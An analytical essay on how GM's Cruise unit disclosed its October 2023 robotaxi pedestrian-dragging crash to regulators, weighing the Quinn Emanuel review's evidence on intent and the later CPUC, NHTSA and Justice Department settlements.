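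Michigan Public (2023) quoted a harsher view from Missy Cummings, who runs a robotics center at George Mason University. She called the company a "bull in a china shop" and said people in her field had expected it to have the worst accident. She said this after the crash, so it is weak evidence that anyone predicted one. Some of Mathews' sources thought Cruise had expanded before its cars were ready, but another said the company had tested them thoroughly before charging for rides.

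Industry norms are a weak defense of Cruise's conduct, because Cruise needed permits to put its cars on public streets and the agencies that issued them had to be able to trust its account. Cruise was still fairly open by the standards of technology companies, which seldom volunteer bad news and rarely publish anything as detailed about their own failures. It contacted officials overnight and gave one regulator the full video the same day. Koopman says companies in the industry commonly tell regulators only what they ask for. This helps explain why so many experienced people went along with the plan.

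Cecilia Ziniti, who worked on Cruise's legal team in 2018 and 2019, was more sympathetic to the staff. In *Cruise's Handling of the October Incident*, Ziniti (2024) wrote that establishing facts during a crisis is very hard, and that writing memos afterward "at $2000/hour" is much easier. This is a fair defense of Cruise's conduct on the first night, but a weaker one of its conduct on the afternoon of 3 October, by which time its engineers had already explained the crash to its leaders. Ziniti was also struck that nobody in the war room channel watched the full video for hours after it became available, though this was largely because of Cruise's notification system.

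Quinn Emanuel probably overstated its conclusion that the DMV's suspension was the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound" by Cruise's managers, since the DMV's first reason was how the car had behaved. If Cruise had briefed the DMV frankly, it might have kept the agency's trust and still had its permits suspended.

The diagnosis also covers only Cruise's managers. According to Mathews, GM's head of product safety and one of its senior lawyers met regularly with Cruise's leaders, and Cruise reported all major incidents to its board and to GM. If so, an account of the leadership failure should cover what GM noticed and did, which strengthens Smith's complaint that the report includes so little about the parent company.

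### Recommendations and what Cruise did with them

Quinn Emanuel grouped its recommendations under six headings:

- Culture and organization: commit to openness from the top, and consider a small regulatory team that reports to the chief executive.
- Training: teach managers what regulators require and expect, and repeat the training regularly.
- Leadership: put a small crisis team with real authority in charge, and keep it in place until the crisis is over.
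- Process: revise the incident playbook, and gather evidence faster from video, people at the scene and remote assistance staff. Cruise had not spoken to the remote staff on duty until more than a week after the crash.
- Legal, government affairs and communications: reform all three, and consider hiring former senior officials.
- Reporting: have both a safety chief or senior engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every crash report, and amend reports promptly as facts emerge.

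These recommendations mostly follow from the failures that the firm documented. They would have helped officials learn about the dragging sooner, but would not have made the car less likely to drag someone. Koopman recommends some more practical measures, such as rehearsing crisis responses and having remote staff call emergency services whenever they suspect an injury. He suggests that someone with no stake in the company's preferred story should coordinate its communications.

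Cruise accepted the conclusions and promised to act on every recommendation. Most of the personnel changes had already happened. Quinn Emanuel counted 11 people who had been directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators and had since left. The company's departures included Vogt, the nine people dismissed in December, McLear, and Cruise's other co-founder, chief product officer Dan Kan. Cruise had also created the post of chief safety officer.

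By May 2024 Steve Kenner, who had led automotive safety at Ford, held that post. Kenner told Mathews that he could veto any step in returning the cars to the road, even with human drivers, and that GM's head of product safety had joined all his meetings with NHTSA. These changes shifted who held power and went beyond what Quinn Emanuel had asked for. Mathews did not report whether Cruise had also set up the regulatory team or the smaller crisis team.

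The executives who left have said little in public about the findings. Two months before the report, Vogt celebrated more than 250,000 driverless rides in his resignation post, which CBS News quoted in *CEO, co-founder of Cruise Kyle Vogt resigns from position*. He did not respond to a request for comment the day the report was released, according to Fortune (2024). Both he and McLear later declined to comment to Mathews.

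Eric Danko, the senior director of federal affairs, told Quinn Emanuel that he stood by the NHTSA briefing because the agency could have asked questions. But Vogt wrote to colleagues after the suspension that he was struggling to understand why the government affairs team had not volunteered the second movement, and that he remembered "getting inconsistent reports as to what was shared". Quinn Emanuel treated this as evidence against him, because a chief executive handling the worst crash in the company's history should have known what his staff were telling regulators.

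## Did Cruise mean to deceive regulators?

Cruise probably did not mean to deceive regulators in the briefings of 3 October. Most of the evidence supports Quinn Emanuel's view that staff meant to show officials the whole crash. The evidence about what Cruise did after those briefings is less favorable to the company. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false written report with intent to influence an investigation.

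### What Quinn Emanuel concluded

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the evidence "reviewed to date does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees "sought to intentionally mislead or hide from regulators" the details of the crash. That finding would still be true if someone had meant to mislead the agencies but never wrote it down or admitted it in an interview.

Elsewhere the firm went further, writing that Cruise "had the intent to affirmatively disclose" the dragging by playing the full video, and that staff tried to do so "in good faith". These are positive findings about what people were thinking, and they need more evidence than the cautious version does. They also give readers some basis for concluding that the report cleared Cruise.

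The finding is only about regulators. It doesn't cover Cruise's deliberate decision not to correct reporters, which is ambiguous evidence about the leaders' attitude to regulators. They were clearly willing to withhold damaging facts, but the head of communications also told colleagues that regulators would see the full video.

### Evidence of good faith

The best evidence that Cruise did not mean to deceive regulators comes from the NHTSA briefing. Beforehand, staff discussed whether to show the agency the full video or a 14-second version that leaves out the dragging. They chose the full video because they did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball", according to messages that Quinn Emanuel reviewed. Afterward Andrew Rubenstein, a Cruise lawyer who had been on the call, told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. He wrote that Cruise would send the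 complete version and that he expected questions about it, which he would hardly have written if he had wanted to hide the dragging. Cruise sent the video within three hours.

Quinn Emanuel thought it implausible that Cruise would give the video to NHTSA while trying to conceal it from the DMV. The argument has some merit, since agencies talk to each other and the DMV did learn about the second movement from another agency. But NHTSA had asked for the video and sent an upload link, and the DMV did not get a copy until it asked for one.

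The firm also relied on the afternoon meeting at which city officials saw the full video. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the government affairs employees who had argued for showing the video had not watched it and did not know that it included the dragging, so they were not choosing to reveal the dragging.

In *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024), lawyers for the city's transport agency also objected to treating meetings with city officials as evidence of good faith.

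### Evidence against

Matt Wood, the engineer who played the videos, made a remark on the NHTSA call that later troubled his colleagues. An official asked whether remote staff could tell that the pedestrian was trapped, and Wood said yes. Some people on the call recalled him adding that "the last thing you would want to do" was move with a pedestrian underneath, which the car had done. Another thought that the official had made the "last thing" comment and Wood had agreed.

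Quinn Emanuel accepted that Wood was probably talking about keeping the car still while rescuers freed the pedestrian. That fits the conversation, because first responders had repeatedly told remote staff not to let the car move. But the remark could have led NHTSA to believe that the car had never moved with her underneath. On 23 October, as the DMV's suspension approached, Cruise's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, wrote that the legal team needed to tell Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, about the remark.

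There is also evidence that some staff were glad the DMV had missed the dragging. One interviewee said that a colleague who attended the DMV briefing had called Cruise "kind of lucky" that nobody asked. A second interviewee recalled the same person saying something like "we dodged a bullet". In a text message that November, an employee attributed a similar remark to another senior participant, but later said he had not heard it himself.

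Quinn Emanuel replied that relief does not establish an intent to deceive "in the first instance". I agree, and relief that officials "didn't notice" suggests that the speaker thought the dragging had been shown on the screen. But the reply does not address what happened after the briefing. If these accounts are accurate, at least one person left knowing that the DMV had missed something important, and nobody called the agency to correct the misunderstanding.

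### Which video did the DMV see?

The DMV maintains that the footage it saw on 3 October ended at the car's first stop. In one passage, Quinn Emanuel wrote that all but one of the Cruise participants said the DMV was shown the full video, and that the other participant said he shared the DMV's recollection. In another passage, it wrote that several participants believed the DMV was shown the full video and others could not remember.

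Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer. They confirmed that he had the full video at the time, along with other versions, and that he had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not tell which version he had played. Wood pointed out that his media player's history listed only the full video, but he could not remember whether he had used that program or a web browser. The meeting agenda linked to the 12-second clip.

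Some of the DMV's own statements support Cruise on this point. The 12-second clip ends before the Cruise car hits the pedestrian, so it cannot be the footage the DMV described. On 13 October, when Cruise showed the DMV a different recording, an official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. Most likely, Wood started the full video and the officials never saw the end of it, as had happened with NHTSA an hour earlier. Quinn Emanuel largely agreed. But the 14-second video would also roughly fit the DMV's description, so the question remains open.

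Quinn Emanuel called the debate over the video "really beside the point", because nobody told the DMV about the dragging in any case. That is right about what Cruise owed the agency, but the debate matters for intent, because choosing a clip that left out the dragging would be much stronger evidence of deceit than a bad internet connection.

Cruise's conduct over the following two weeks weakened its case. On 10 October the DMV asked in writing for footage from nine cameras, starting a minute before the collision. Staff debated what to send, citing legal concerns, and sent nothing that night. Three days later they showed the DMV a nine-minute recording from six cameras and said technical problems explained the missing views. The recording covered the second movement but lacked the low front views that showed it most clearly.

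One official thought the recording skipped something. An official also wanted to confirm that the car had stayed stopped until remote staff connected, so the DMV apparently still did not understand what had happened. Cruise uploaded the full video later that day, after officials insisted. At a meeting on 16 October, the DMV and the California Highway Patrol accused Cruise of misleading them.

After the suspension, Bleich wrote to Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, that when he asked colleagues what Cruise had shared, their accounts blurred dates and lacked details. He did not know "if this is deliberate" or whether they could not remember. Quinn Emanuel had to rely on the same people's memories.

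### What Cruise told the CPUC

The CPUC dispute concerns a phone call between Jose Alvarado, Cruise's main contact with the commission, and Ashlyn Kong, a CPUC analyst. Alvarado says he offered to play the full video and warned Kong that it was hard to watch, and that Kong declined. Kong stated in a sworn declaration that Alvarado neither showed nor offered any footage.

Quinn Emanuel found some support for Alvarado's account in messages that predate the CPUC's accusations. On 10 October Prashanthi Raman, Cruise's vice president of global government affairs, wrote that Cruise had offered the video but had not shown it because the analyst "did not request" it. Alvarado wrote on 24 October that Cruise "did offer". Raman's message is stronger evidence because by the 24th Cruise expected the DMV to suspend its permits. But Raman was probably repeating what Alvarado had told her, so the two messages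 may both reflect only Alvarado's account, and neither version can be ruled out.

There is no such doubt about Cruise's written answer to the commission. In the sworn *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa*, a second analyst described sending Cruise a data request on 5 October. Cruise replied two weeks later that the car had tried to reach a "minimal risk condition" by "pulling out of the lane", but did not mention that a woman was underneath the car.

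Cruise staff left the dragging out of their written answer to the commission on 19 October, although they attached the full video and so did not conceal it altogether. The confusion of the first day cannot explain this, because NHTSA had complained about the omission on 13 October and the DMV on the 16th. The written answer is better evidence than anything said in the briefings that staff were reluctant to put the dragging into words.

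### The written reports to NHTSA

NHTSA's Standing General Order required Cruise to report the crash within a day and to update the report on the tenth day. On the form, NHTSA asks for a written description of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise omitted the dragging from both reports.

A paralegal drafted the 1-day report and sent it for approval at 11:30 a.m. on 3 October to Fenrick, Rubenstein and Erik Moser, a communications director. The draft changed in small ways before filing. For instance, it first described the Nissan as "launching" the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car, and later as "deflecting" her. Nobody raised the dragging, and the paralegal told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about it. But Fenrick had called the car's movement the "biggest issue" that same morning, and Rubenstein knew that NHTSA had not seen it on the video. The paralegal filed the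 report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video.

Some staff told the lawyers they thought the form covered only the collision itself. The employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system, who was on vacation at the time, disagreed, as did Quinn Emanuel. The term "post-crash" makes the narrower reading hard to defend.

Rubenstein defended the omission in a draft answer for a staff meeting that Vogt held after the suspension. He wrote that the report's purpose was to notify NHTSA that a crash had happened, and that Cruise had already shown the agency the full video that morning. His own message on 3 October contradicts the claim about the video. Fenrick approved the draft, but Cruise did not use it. Quinn Emanuel faulted the draft for misreading the reporting rule but did not comment on the contradiction.

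The paralegal handled the 10-day report alone and needed approval only if he decided that something should be updated. He asked colleagues on Slack for any news about the incident, particularly about the pedestrian. One answered "Unfortunately no", referring to the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean that there was no news about the incident at all, checked the incident database, and reported that there were "no updates". Days earlier, Forbes had published a local politician's account of the dragging.

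This looks much more like carelessness than deceit. It is also a serious failure, because no lawyer appears to have read a required federal report on the worst crash in the company's history.

The third report was different because GM stepped in. After speaking with GM, Bleich asked for the 1-day report and pressed for an update that was "complete and accurate". Rubenstein thought an update was unnecessary because Cruise was about to describe the dragging in its recall filing. GM pressed again, and on 3 November Cruise reported that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward". By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's permits and the dragging was widely known.

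### The CPUC settlement and the review's independence

The CPUC judge, Robert Mason, drew on Quinn Emanuel's report when he questioned Cruise on 6 February 2024. According to Local News Matters, John Potter, a Quinn Emanuel lawyer, told him that the "us versus them" attitude had "permeated" all ranks of Cruise. Mason compared Cruise's dealings with the commission to Eddie Haskell, a television character who smiles widely while telling half the truth.

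When Mason asked again why Cruise should not pay $112,500 instead of the $75,000 it had offered, Craig Glidden immediately agreed to the higher figure. The judge also doubted that Cruise's other offers were worth much, because they were mostly to hand over data the commission could demand anyway.

San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, opposed the settlement. It wrote that the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports were not an "accurate or complete accounting", and that the commission should not rely only on facts from reports that Cruise had commissioned. It wanted further fact-finding and rules on giving the commission complete video. The agency did not list specific errors, except to say that the fire department rejected any suggestion that its public statements had been inaccurate. SFMTA was also a longtime critic of Cruise, so its view is not neutral either.

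The commission approved the settlement that June anyway. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the payment was the maximum allowed, $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise had withheld information. The payment is weak evidence about Cruise's intent, because the rule at issue forbids misleading the commission, and Cruise conceded at the hearing that good faith was irrelevant to whether it had broken that rule.

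Local News Matters also noted that Quinn Emanuel had represented GM in other matters, which gave the firm a reason to keep GM happy beyond the fee for this review. There is no sign that the firm suppressed evidence, but it may have interpreted the evidence too generously. It found innocent explanations for Wood's remark and for the relief after the DMV briefing. Each explanation is plausible by itself, but a firm with no tie to GM might have been slower to conclude that Cruise acted in good faith.

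### The two federal settlements

NHTSA was the first federal agency to settle with Cruise. In its *Consent Order*, dated 26 September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over the 1-day and 10-day reports. The agency asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed them, but did not find that anyone had meant to deceive. Cruise also had to submit a plan to improve its crash reporting, and to report regularly on its operations, software and traffic violations.

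Cruise told NHTSA that it had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added necessary details about the automated system or the incident to four of them. All four involved low-speed crashes without severe injuries. These corrections make it less likely that the October omission was a special plan to hide one crash, and suggest that Cruise habitually said too little about what its cars had done.

The Justice Department went further on 14 November 2024, when it announced a deferred prosecution agreement with Cruise. The company admitted a criminal charge of providing NHTSA with a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation of the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors can pursue the charge if the company breaks the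 agreement's terms within three years.

In their announcement, prosecutors focus on the 1-day report and mention the 10-day report only as a missed chance to correct it. Like Quinn Emanuel, they say that Cruise staff tried to show NHTSA the dragging during the video briefing, but technical problems stopped that part from playing. The agreement therefore doesn't contradict the firm's finding about the briefings, and the charge doesn't concern the DMV or the CPUC.

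Cruise's later admission conflicts with Quinn Emanuel's finding on the 1-day report. The firm's conclusion covered all of Cruise's dealings with regulators, and it blamed the omission in that report on poor supervision and a misreading of the rules. Ten months later, Cruise admitted that the report was false and that there was intent behind it.

It is less clear how much that admission proves. The charge covers an intent to "influence" an investigation as well as to obstruct one, so Cruise could admit it without conceding that it planned to keep the dragging secret from an agency that already had the video. Companies also settle to avoid a trial, and no court tested the evidence. The announcement does not identify whose intent it was, which matters because the paralegal said he did not know about the dragging, while the two lawyers he sent the draft to knew.

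Even so, Cruise's admission deserves more weight than Quinn Emanuel's finding on this one report. The firm had called its finding provisional, and Cruise had strong reason not to admit to a crime that it thought the evidence could not prove. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* overstates what Cruise admitted, since the charge concerned one written report and not everything Cruise had said about the crash.

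Cruise got these terms partly by commissioning and publishing a report that criticized the company. Prosecutors' stated reasons for settling included Cruise's "thorough internal investigation", its decision to publish the findings, and the departure of the employees it had identified as responsible. Their view that the investigation was thorough counts in the report's favor, because they had also interviewed witnesses and seen some privileged documents.

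Cruise separately settled with the pedestrian for at least $8 million, according to Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024). The criminal agreement did not cover the Securities and Exchange Commission's inquiry.

Both federal settlements were set to last longer than the robotaxi business. NHTSA's order had a base term of two years, to 26 September 2026, which the agency could extend by up to a year. It binds Cruise's parent companies and successors as well. The criminal agreement runs until November 2027. Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025 GM was ending its robotaxi development, a move it expected to save about $1 billion a year.
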